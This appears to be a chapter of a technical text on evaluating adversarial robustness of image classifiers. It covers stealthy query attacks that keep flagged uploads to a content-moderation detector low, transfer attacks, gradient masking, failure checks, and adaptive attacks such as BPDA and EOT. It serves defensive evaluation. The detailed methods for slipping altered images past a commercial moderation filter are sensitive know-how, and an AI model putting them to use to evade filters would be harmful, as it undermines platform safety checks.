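Researchers usually measure a decision-based attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this can misstate the effort, because a query that the system flags as prohibited content may cost the attacker an account, while an innocent-looking one costs almost nothing. They propose measuring

cost = total queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag.

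They first counted both kinds of query in existing attacks on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, using ImageNet photos. ImageNet has no prohibited content, so they counted a query as flagged whenever the model returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. RayS, one of the attacks they tested, is an ℓ∞ method that looks for the boundary along directions made only of +1s and −1s.

| Attack | Median distance reached | Total queries | Flagged queries |
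|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 10 in ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | 10 in ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | 10 in ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | 10 in ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

These totals understate the number of queries needed to break every image, because they only bring the median distance down to the target, and about half the images still need a larger change. An ℓ2 distance of 10 is also more than three times the reference budget for ImageNet.

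Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the boundary search. The usual search halves the interval each time, and about half of its queries land on the flagged side. An attacker can instead start from the allowed image and move towards the original in tiny steps, stopping at the first flag. The paper's title comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you have to try the floors in order from the bottom, but with two you can take large steps until the first egg breaks, then small steps within the last interval.

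| Search over 10,000 positions | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the interval | 14 | About 7 |
| One position at a time | 10,000 | 1 |
| Steps of 100, then steps of 1 | About 200 | 2 |

The new search worked well for RayS, especially when the attack stopped searching as soon as the distance had clearly improved. With single steps, this cut flagged queries from 244 to about 103 but raised unflagged queries from 84 to about 287. The two-stage version needed about 138 flagged and 77 unflagged queries, both fewer than the original 244 and 84.

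The results for ℓ2 attacks were much less practical. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but it raised unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.1 million. An attacker benefits only if a flagged query is at least roughly 3,300 times as bad as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the earlier stealthy attacks for ignoring the burden of unflagged queries and proposes minimising a total that counts both kinds. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flags are plenty to alert a defender, so even the reduced number may be too many.

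Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. RayS reached a median change of 32/255 with 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The stealthy version used 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79. The changes were visible but left the content recognisable. The detector accepted only ordinary image files, in which the smallest possible change is 1/255. This restriction probably made it harder to attack than the laboratory models.

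### Setting a query limit for a deployed service

The service's own rules are a good starting point for estimating how much a flagged query hurts an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues looked at Facebook's published rules in 2023, which let a user upload 1,000 photos to an album but banned them from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. From rules like these, they estimated that one flagged query hurts an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones.

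Suppose a site allows each account 1,000 uploads a day and suspends it after seven violations. The evaluator expects an attacker with 12 accounts who needs to succeed within three days. The attacker can make at most 12 × 1,000 × 3 = 36,000 queries, of which at most 12 × 7 = 84 can be flagged. If the site used the commercial detector, a typical stealthy RayS attack would stay within both limits, but the original version would exceed the limit on flagged queries.

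The image-moderation specification given earlier allows 20 uploads, each from a new account. That limit suits someone who edits photos by hand and fails most of the time. An attacker who starts from an allowed picture could make many uploads before the filter blocks one. For that attacker, the evaluator should allow 20 blocked uploads and set a separate, much higher limit on total uploads.

The query limit also has to match what the service returns. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) describes query attackers by both the number of queries and the detail of the answers. A service that returns exact probabilities needs a score-based test, but rounding them to two decimal places may hide the small changes that finite-difference estimates depend on.

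Any single query limit is partly a guess, so the evaluator should report the success rate at several, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. An average query count can be misleading if it leaves out failures. Suppose attack A breaks 50% of the images with 200 queries each, while attack B breaks the same images just as quickly and another 30% with 2,000 queries each. B is stronger, but its average over successful attacks is 875 queries, against 200 for A. *SoK* (2023), a survey of pitfalls in black-box evaluation, recommends comparing attacks by time.

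### Borrowing another model's gradient

In a *transfer attack*, the attacker crafts the input without querying the target model. They run a white-box attack on a *substitute model*, which they have downloaded or trained, and submit the result to the target.

In the linear example, this works when the substitute's weights have the same signs as the target's. Suppose the target has weights (1, −2, 1) and the substitute has (2, −1, 1). The worst ℓ∞ change for the substitute is also the worst for the target. If the substitute's third weight were negative, the attacker would move the third entry the wrong way. With a budget of 0.2, the target's score would then fall only from 0.6 to 0.2, and the attack would fail.

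Networks trained for the same task often share enough of these directions for an attack on one to work on another. Researchers disagree about why. The networks may have similar decision boundaries or similar gradients, or they may rely on the same faint patterns in the data that people don't notice. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten such theories and notes that much of the supporting evidence comes from simple attacks, large budgets and undefended models.

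*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for some untargeted attacks. ViT and Swin are *vision transformers*, which divide a picture into patches instead of relying mainly on convolutional filters.

| Attack and substitute | ResNet-50 | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
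|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Repeated FGSM steps on ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| The same, with momentum | 99.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| With momentum, on four convolutional networks | 99.4% | 65.3% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| OPS on ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Strengthening an attack on the substitute model can make it less effective on the target. Repeating FGSM's step doubled its success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on both transformers, because the attack overfitted to details specific to ResNet-50. Momentum reduces this problem by smoothing the direction of successive steps, and attacking several substitutes at once favours perturbations that work on all of them. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

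Most attacks in the benchmark succeeded on about 40% of pictures against the adversarially trained model (last column), however well they did against other models. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a success, so many of these may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. Their targeted results support this reading, since ordinary mistakes rarely produce the attacker's chosen label. Against the same model, every targeted attack except OPS succeeded on 0.3% of pictures or fewer, while OPS succeeded on 45.2%.

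Wang and colleagues also advise evaluators to save the altered picture as an ordinary image file before testing it, because saving rounds the pixel values, which may undo the attack.

### How much the substitute matters

Changing the substitute model can affect a result more than changing the attack. Djilani and colleagues tested both normally and adversarially trained substitutes at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. GHOST is a transfer attack that randomly varies the substitute's internal connections, and BASES uses queries to adjust the weights it gives several substitutes.

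| Target | Attack | Ordinary substitutes | Substitutes including robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Robust Swin-L | GHOST | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Robust Swin-L | BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |

An evaluator who used only normally trained substitute models would conclude that the BASES attack is almost harmless to Swin-L, a large, adversarially trained transformer. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that attacks transfer better between models trained in the same way.

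The results of every transfer attack and of hybrid attacks such as BASES, which combine substitutes with queries, depend on the substitute model. Zheng and colleagues compared 59 black-box attacks and found that the best score-based and decision-based methods were both hybrids. Square Attack, Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS use no substitute, so their results don't depend on one.

For a transfer or hybrid attack, the evaluator should try several substitute models and report the architecture and training of each. If the attacker may submit five versions of an image, it is reasonable to count the image as broken when any of five substitutes produces a working attack. If the attacker has only one attempt, the evaluator has to choose one substitute in advance and report only its success rate.

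### Results on ordinary and robust classifiers

Djilani and colleagues also compared types of black-box attack on 5,000 ImageNet images, again with a perturbation limit of 4/255. All the substitute models in this comparison had ordinary training. LGV attacks several variants of one substitute. TREMBA uses substitutes to learn a smaller set of possible changes, then searches that set by querying the target model.

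| Attack | Information used | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Substitute only | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Substitutes and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | Substitutes and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | Queries only | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |

Standard adversarial training was enough to stop most of these attacks. The choice of substitutes explains some of the drop in their success, as the BASES result on Swin-L showed. Square Attack, which doesn't use substitutes, was the strongest attack on both robust models. The query limits probably don't explain the drop, because BASES and TREMBA remained much weaker against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 even with four times as many queries.

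These success rates are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who allowed changes four times as large. When Djilani and colleagues raised their budget to 16/255 and doubled the limit for attacks that used only queries, the gap between the ordinary and trained ResNet-50 narrowed.

Models can also rank differently under black-box attacks. One defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one came second in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, with 58.5% robust accuracy, but several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that attacks crafted on ordinary substitute models transfer to the ordinary network in the combination.

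### What a black-box result supports

The success rate of a black-box attack estimates how often an attacker with the same queries, substitute models and method would succeed. For a service that keeps its model private, this may be the most relevant figure for deciding how many accounts to allow or how quickly to suspend them.

A low success rate is much weaker evidence about the worst case. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 16.1% of pictures, while AutoAttack, which also uses gradients, succeeded on 43.8%. On Swin-L, the figures were 8.7% and 26.0%. An evaluator who used only Square Attack would have missed more than half of the errors that AutoAttack found, and AutoAttack may have missed others.

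A black-box attack can find more errors than a white-box one when the model's gradients are misleading, so it is a useful check on white-box results. When the gradients are reliable, the evaluator should use a white-box attack to estimate worst-case error and report the black-box success rate separately, with the query limit and substitute models used.

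## Recognising an attack that has failed

A high measured robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak, so the evaluator has to test the attack as well as the model.

### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but its adversarial examples remain. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a proof, and seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues trace the masking to non-differentiable steps, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode.

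A *non-differentiable* step has no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every entry of the input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the three-entry classifier from the earlier examples. A tiny change to an entry almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the adversarial example (0.4, 0.3, 0) contains only multiples of 0.1, so rounding doesn't change it and its score is still −0.2. JPEG compression, which some defences apply to every picture, causes the same difficulty because it also rounds values.

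Randomness inside a defence makes the gradient unreliable. Suppose the margin's true slope is −1, but noise either adds 3 to each measurement or subtracts 3 from it, with equal probability. The attacker measures either 2 or −4, so a step based on one measurement goes the wrong way half the time. The average of 25 measurements has the right sign about 95% of the time.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence repeats a computation many times before it classifies the input, because the backward pass multiplies together the slopes of all the repetitions. If each of 200 repetitions halves the gradient, the final gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of the original, which is stored as zero in 32-bit floating point. If each one doubles it, the final gradient is too large to store.

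Developers can also cause gradient masking by accident. Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak form of adversarial training that uses only FGSM can give a network misleading gradients near each training image. FGSM then fails to find errors that still exist within the perturbation budget.

### A gradient of exactly zero

Masking can also come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Suppose a model has two labels and the true label's logit is higher by g. The cross-entropy loss and its slope with respect to g are

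loss = log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), slope = −1/(1 + eᵍ).

If g = 110, the slope is about −e⁻¹¹⁰, or −1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the slope as zero. Every entry of the input gradient is then zero too, and so is its sign. PGD stays at its starting point however many steps it takes. Restarts only move it to other random points, where it is likely to get stuck again.

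Dividing both logits by 10 leaves every predicted label unchanged but reduces the gap to 11, where the slope is about −1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Although this slope is still small, PGD takes full steps again because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry under an ℓ∞ budget. The two versions of the model have the same adversarial examples, yet the same attack could yield a high robust accuracy for one and a low one for the other. The margin loss avoids this problem because its slope with respect to g is −1 at any gap.

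Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, reproduced this fault with defensive distillation on 100 MNIST digits. PGD left 95% accuracy when it used the model's probabilities and 1% when it used the logits. Auto-PGD, which chooses the step size automatically, did no better with cross-entropy, leaving 99% accuracy, but left 0% with the DLR loss.

### Checks by comparison

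In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a list of checks for faults like these. Most compare two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can and so should never do worse.

Accuracy should reach zero when the perturbation budget ε is large enough. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey picture a single label, so if ten labels are equally common, its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for any model that uses more than one label. If an attack still leaves 30% accuracy at that budget, it has missed errors that exist. Measured accuracy should also never rise as ε grows.

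An iterative attack should fool the model on at least as many images as FGSM does, because it could take FGSM's single step and stop there. If FGSM succeeds on more images, the iterative attack is probably getting stuck. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. If the loss keeps moving in the wrong direction, a smaller step size may help.

**White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks**, because an attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them. As with an ensemble, the evaluator should compare the attacks image by image. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 400 images and the black-box Square Attack breaks 250. The totals are in the expected order, but if the gradient attack failed on 60 of those 250, the evaluator should find out why. Carlini and colleagues recommend including at least one attack that uses only labels, since a defence can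 disable a score-based attack by hiding or rounding the model's scores. This check is weaker for randomised models, which often defeat both kinds of black-box attack.

**Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack missed.** Random changes are a very inefficient way to cause errors, so if they cause one that a gradient attack missed, the attack has probably malfunctioned. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random changes each. Finding no errors this way is weak evidence of robustness. With 100,000 random changes, the search has a 95% chance of finding an error only if errors make up at least 3 in 100,000 of the permitted changes, and a gradient attack can find much smaller regions of error.

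**Adding steps should eventually stop improving the attack.** The doubling test described earlier checks for this. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues mention a case that needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

When one of these checks fails, the evaluator can look for the cause by simplifying the model. For a randomised defence, they fix one random choice and run the attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the reason. They can also remove the defence and attack the undefended network. If that network also appears robust, something other than the defence is breaking the attack.

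### Passing the checks proves little

Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient. Athalye and colleagues give a similar caution about their own list of five warning signs, which covers all but the last of these checks. Some developers still treated the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence didn't mask its gradients.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and had passed all five checks. They tested it on 100 ImageNet labels with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the noise appeared to help, with accuracy at 50.9% without it and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with noise fell to 44.5%, below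 that of the network without noise.

FGSM left the noisy network at 71.2% accuracy, so PGD did beat the one-step attack, as it should. The noise weakened both attacks without changing their order, which shows that comparing two attacks can miss a fault that affects both.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues proposed a more direct approach of recording what the attack does on each image. They defined six indicators, each a yes-or-no test for one kind of failure.

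| Indicator | What the evaluator examines | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient | It is zero, or the code returns an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | It differs from the original loss by at least 10% on average |
| Silent success | Every point the attack visited | The attack found an error but returned a later point that the model gets right |
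| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far at each step | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement |
| Transfer failure | The altered input, on the real model and on the simplified copy that the attack used | It fools only the copy |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack with no limit on ε | It finds no error |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before the main attack, since running it on useless gradients would waste computation. The checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure come after the attack and cover all the images. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the evaluator reruns it on ten images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

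Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming error, in the versions of PGD they examined in four popular attack libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). Each version returned the last point of the run even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defence, this bug hid the model's errors on 23% of the images.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on flawed evaluations of seven defences, using 100 images for each. Every evaluation triggered at least two indicators. The original attacks had left accuracies between 32% and 95%, and repaired attacks reduced them to between 0% and 9%. No indicator was triggered by the two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network.

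These results are encouraging but not an independent test, because earlier work had already shown that six of the seven evaluations were flawed, and Pintor and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at the same models. This probably matters little for unstable predictions, because the average change in loss was above 40% for the two noisy models and at most about 3% for the rest. The threshold for incomplete optimisation is cruder. One of the flawed attacks had only ten steps, so its "last ten steps" were the whole run, and the indicator would have flagged any progress.

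The unconstrained test also flagged six other published defences, most of them from RobustBench. Without a limit, Auto-PGD failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck, but not how many errors it misses at 8/255, where the search is much more confined. Running another attack at 8/255 would be a better test of that.

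The standard tools now use some of these ideas. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack's code now displays warnings about problems such as randomness in the model and zero gradients. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when the model's accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks. That flag can miss masked gradients if Square Attack also performs badly.

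### Planting an error

A check on the attack's behaviour can catch only the failures that its designer thought of. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead altered the model so that an adversarial example was certain to exist, then tested whether the attack could find it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

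1. Generate random points well inside the ε limit around the image, and others exactly at the limit.
2. Run all of them through the network without its last layer, and record the outputs, called *features*.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the original image and the inner points, the other for the points at the limit. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the new model from the original image, with the same method and settings as in the real evaluation.

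Every perturbation of the maximum permitted size now switches the label. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it finds a label-switching perturbation within the limit, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The new model keeps almost all of the original network because the fault that makes the attack fail is often in that part. If the defence rounds its input, the new model does too, and PGD gets stuck in both. Replacing the last layer would remove a fault in that layer, such as logits that differ by 110. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones.

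The test has to be hard enough to separate good attacks from bad ones. Zimmermann and colleagues measure its difficulty with a random attack that tries about as many points as the real attack. They start with the hardest version and make it easier until the real attack almost always succeeds. An evaluator could make the test easy enough for a weak attack to pass, so the score is informative only if the random attack does much worse. Using more inner points or moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted errors makes the test harder.

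Three attacks were compared on one defence. PGD left the real model with 32.3% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.2% and FAB with 0.7%. As the boundary was moved to make the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD found fewer of the planted errors, while FAB still found all of them. The test therefore identified the strongest of the three attacks without using the results on the real model.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences against ℓ∞ changes whose original attacks were too weak or wrongly applied. It detected the faulty attack in 11 of them. The lowest score they describe was 0.04, for a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

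The two evaluations that passed had different problems. In one, the attack tried to change the model's predicted label rather than cause a wrong prediction, so it sometimes corrected the model when it was already wrong. The planted-error test couldn't reveal this mistake because the new model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, and even the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time.

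An attack with a low score can still be useful. Four of the 13 improved attacks also scored below 0.95, although each had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defence it targeted. Their low scores suggest that even stronger attacks may exist.

Defences that detect and reject adversarial examples need a second version of the test. If the detector rarely rejects the new model's inputs, an attack could pass the ordinary test while ignoring the detector. In the second version, called the *inverted test*, the attack has to find a planted error that the detector does reject. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

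### Following the attack step by step

A plot of the loss during an attack can show whether the attack is working, but it is a poor measure of the model's robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. One version was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

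| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

For each network, Durgule followed the attack on 3,000 images that the network originally classified correctly. The average loss rose similarly on both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably separate models of different robustness, but that the number of steps before the first error does. The ordinary network typically failed after one step. The network trained at 0.1 failed at steps spread over the run, and the network trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps.

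The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. Durgule plotted the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two robust networks have nearly the same accuracy, so we would expect similar losses. The 60-point gap appears only at ε = 0.2. Steps to failure couldn't separate the two networks by much at 0.1 either, at least by the end of the run. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy suggests that about 85% of correctly classified images stay correctly classified under attack on one network and 89% on the other.

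The gradient patterns differed, although Durgule also describes them as similar. Durgule measured how closely the gradient's direction at one step matched its direction at the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The more robust network had the less stable gradient, so a steady direction is not a sign of robustness. The study used only one small architecture and one data set, so it can't show how common any of these patterns are.

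The number of steps an attack takes to cause a misclassification is still useful for checking whether the attack has converged. If the model first misclassifies many images in the last few steps of a run, a longer run will probably cause it to misclassify more.

### Finding the fault

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The input gradient is zero, or the code returns an error | Probabilities rounded to 0 or 1, or a non-differentiable step | Use the margin loss on the logits, then remove the model's components one at a time |
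| The gradient changes when the evaluator recalculates it for the same input | Randomness in the model | Fix one random choice and attack again, then average over many |
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | PGD is getting stuck | Plot the loss at each step and try a smaller step size |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no limit on ε | A flat region of the loss, or a programming error | Change the loss, then run the same code on an undefended model |
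| A black-box attack or random search breaks images that survived the gradient attack | Gradient masking | Examine those images and run the planted-error test |
| Doubling the steps still breaks more images | The attack hasn't converged | Keep doubling, and try other step sizes |
| The model makes an error during the run, but the attack reports a failure | The code returns only the last point | Save every altered input that causes an error |
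| The altered input fools a simplified copy but not the full system | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include that part in the attack |
| The model gets some images right only after the attack | The attack is using the predicted label instead of the true one | Check the labels, and count images the model originally got wrong as broken |
| Every comparison looks normal, but the defence is new | A fault that affects all the attacks | Run the planted-error test and compare the score with a random attack's |

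## Adapting the attack to the defence

When something in the defence makes a standard attack fail, the evaluator has to design a new attack that gets around it. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Athalye and colleagues also require that the developer has finished the defence first and that only the threat model restricts the attacker. If the developer then changes the defence to stop the attack, the evaluator needs a new adaptive attack for the new version.

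### Finding what the defence relies on

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe how they attack a defence. They read its paper and code and list reasons it might still be vulnerable. They turn the most promising idea into a loss, choose a method for optimising it, run the attack and revise the loss based on the result. Their final attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried, and usually close to ordinary gradient descent. A simple attack is easier to fix because fewer parts can be at fault.

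A complicated defence may depend on only one or two of its parts. Suppose a system runs five networks on each image and rejects the image if they disagree. An attack that makes all five output the same wrong label never triggers the rejection, so the evaluator doesn't need to attack the rejection rule separately.

### One loss for the whole defence

The loss should be *consistent*, meaning that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Suppose a system has a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Let a be the margin loss, which is positive when the label is wrong, and let b be a score that is positive when the detector accepts the input. The attack succeeds only if a and b are both positive.

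| Altered image | a | b | Outcome | a + b | Smaller of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −3 | Wrong label, but rejected | 2 | −3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | Wrong label and accepted | 0.9 | 0.4 |

An attack that maximises the sum of the two scores selects the first image, which fails, and a better optimiser would not fix this. The smaller of the two scores is a better loss because it is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

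Tramèr and colleagues also recommend a way to attack many detectors without modelling them at all. The attacker picks an ordinary image x* with a different label and minimises

‖h(x + δ) − h(x*)‖,

where h gives the network's features at some inner layer. If the features match, the later layers treat the altered image as an ordinary picture of something else, and so does a detector that relies on those features.

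### A stand-in for steps without a gradient

Athalye and colleagues' repair for non-differentiable steps is called *Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but uses the slope of a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. Many defences apply a cleaning step g to the input before the classifier f. Cleaning is supposed to change an image very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that g does nothing:

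gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

This solves the earlier example in which a defence rounds each entry to the nearest 0.1 before the three-entry classifier. The true gradient is zero, but the stand-in gives the classifier's own weights, (1, −2, 1). With steps of 0.02, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Steps taken | Input | Input after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
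| 0 | (0.60, 0.10, 0.20) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.12, 0.18) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.54, 0.16, 0.14) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| 8 | (0.44, 0.26, 0.04) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) | −0.2 |

The first step seems to achieve nothing, but the attack keeps going in the same direction and causes an error with a change of 0.16.

The stand-in's gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues warn against also using the stand-in on the forward pass. When they tried this, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely, because it was optimising against a different model from the deployed one.

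Treating the step as if it did nothing works badly when the step changes its input a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several cleaning methods on unattacked images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression largely preserve the image, but methods based on diffusion models change it more, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what they do.

Some defences clean the input with a long loop of calculations, g, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that g leaves unchanged. They write the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and adjust z instead of the pixels. They can then leave g out when computing the gradient.

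### Averaging over randomness

If the defence is random, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way. *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT) averages over n independent runs:

gradient of the expected loss ≈ (1/n) × [gradient with random draw r₁ + … + gradient with random draw rₙ].

An attacker facing a randomised defence should draw new random values at every step of the attack. One ICLR 2018 defence randomly resized each picture and padded it to 331 × 331 pixels, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its developers attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a test over many more "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. They reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over random draws from all the combinations.

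The number of draws depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is s, and the noise in a single measurement is roughly normal with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements has the right sign at least 95% of the time if

n ≥ 2.7 × (σ/s)².

That gives 25 draws when the noise is three times the size of the slope, as in the earlier example, and 270 when it is ten times the size. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws were enough for a defence that randomly switches off neurons, while some later attacks on diffusion models used 128.

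To check whether the number of draws is sufficient, an evaluator can compute the average twice with separate draws and measure the cosine similarity between the two results. If the noise is independent between draws, the similarity between either average and the true gradient is roughly the square root of this figure. For example, if two averages of 10 draws have a similarity of 0.25, each has a similarity of about 0.5 to the true gradient. The predicted similarity to the true gradient rises to about 0.76 with 40 draws and 0.92 with 160. The evaluator should also take a sample of images the attack has not broken and keep doubling the number of draws until doing so breaks no more of them.

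Evaluators of a randomised defence also need a rule for what counts as a break. Suppose the defence misclassifies the same altered image in 30% of runs, and the evaluator runs it ten times.

| Rule | Chance that the image counts as broken |
|---|---|
| All ten runs are wrong | 0.0006% |
| At least six runs are wrong | 4.7% |
| At least one run is wrong | 97% |

The last rule suits an attacker who can submit the same image ten times and needs only one success. The middle rule suits a system that takes a majority vote. Athalye and colleagues showed that two of their attacks worked even under the first rule.

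### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues used these methods to test the nine ICLR 2018 defences. They attacked every test image in CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images, aiming for a random wrong label. Most of the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The budget was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, and they used small ℓ2 budgets for input transformations and Defense-GAN.

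| Defence | How it works | What the attack used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s | Stand-in | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | Stand-in, averaging or both | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects inputs at unusual distances from their neighbours | High-confidence errors | 5% |
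| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off neurons | Averaging | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | Averaging | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards more typical ones | Stand-in | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the digit with a similar generated one | Stand-in | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | Standard attacks | 47% |
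| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made for another model | Standard attacks | 15% |

The detector in the third row failed even against an attacker who didn't know it was there. Its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.

Defense-GAN resisted attack partly because of its own imprecision. It is meant to replace each input with the closest digit its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce exactly, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged and had 0% accuracy. The real version searches for the closest digit by gradient descent, which returns a slightly different digit and often undoes the attack.

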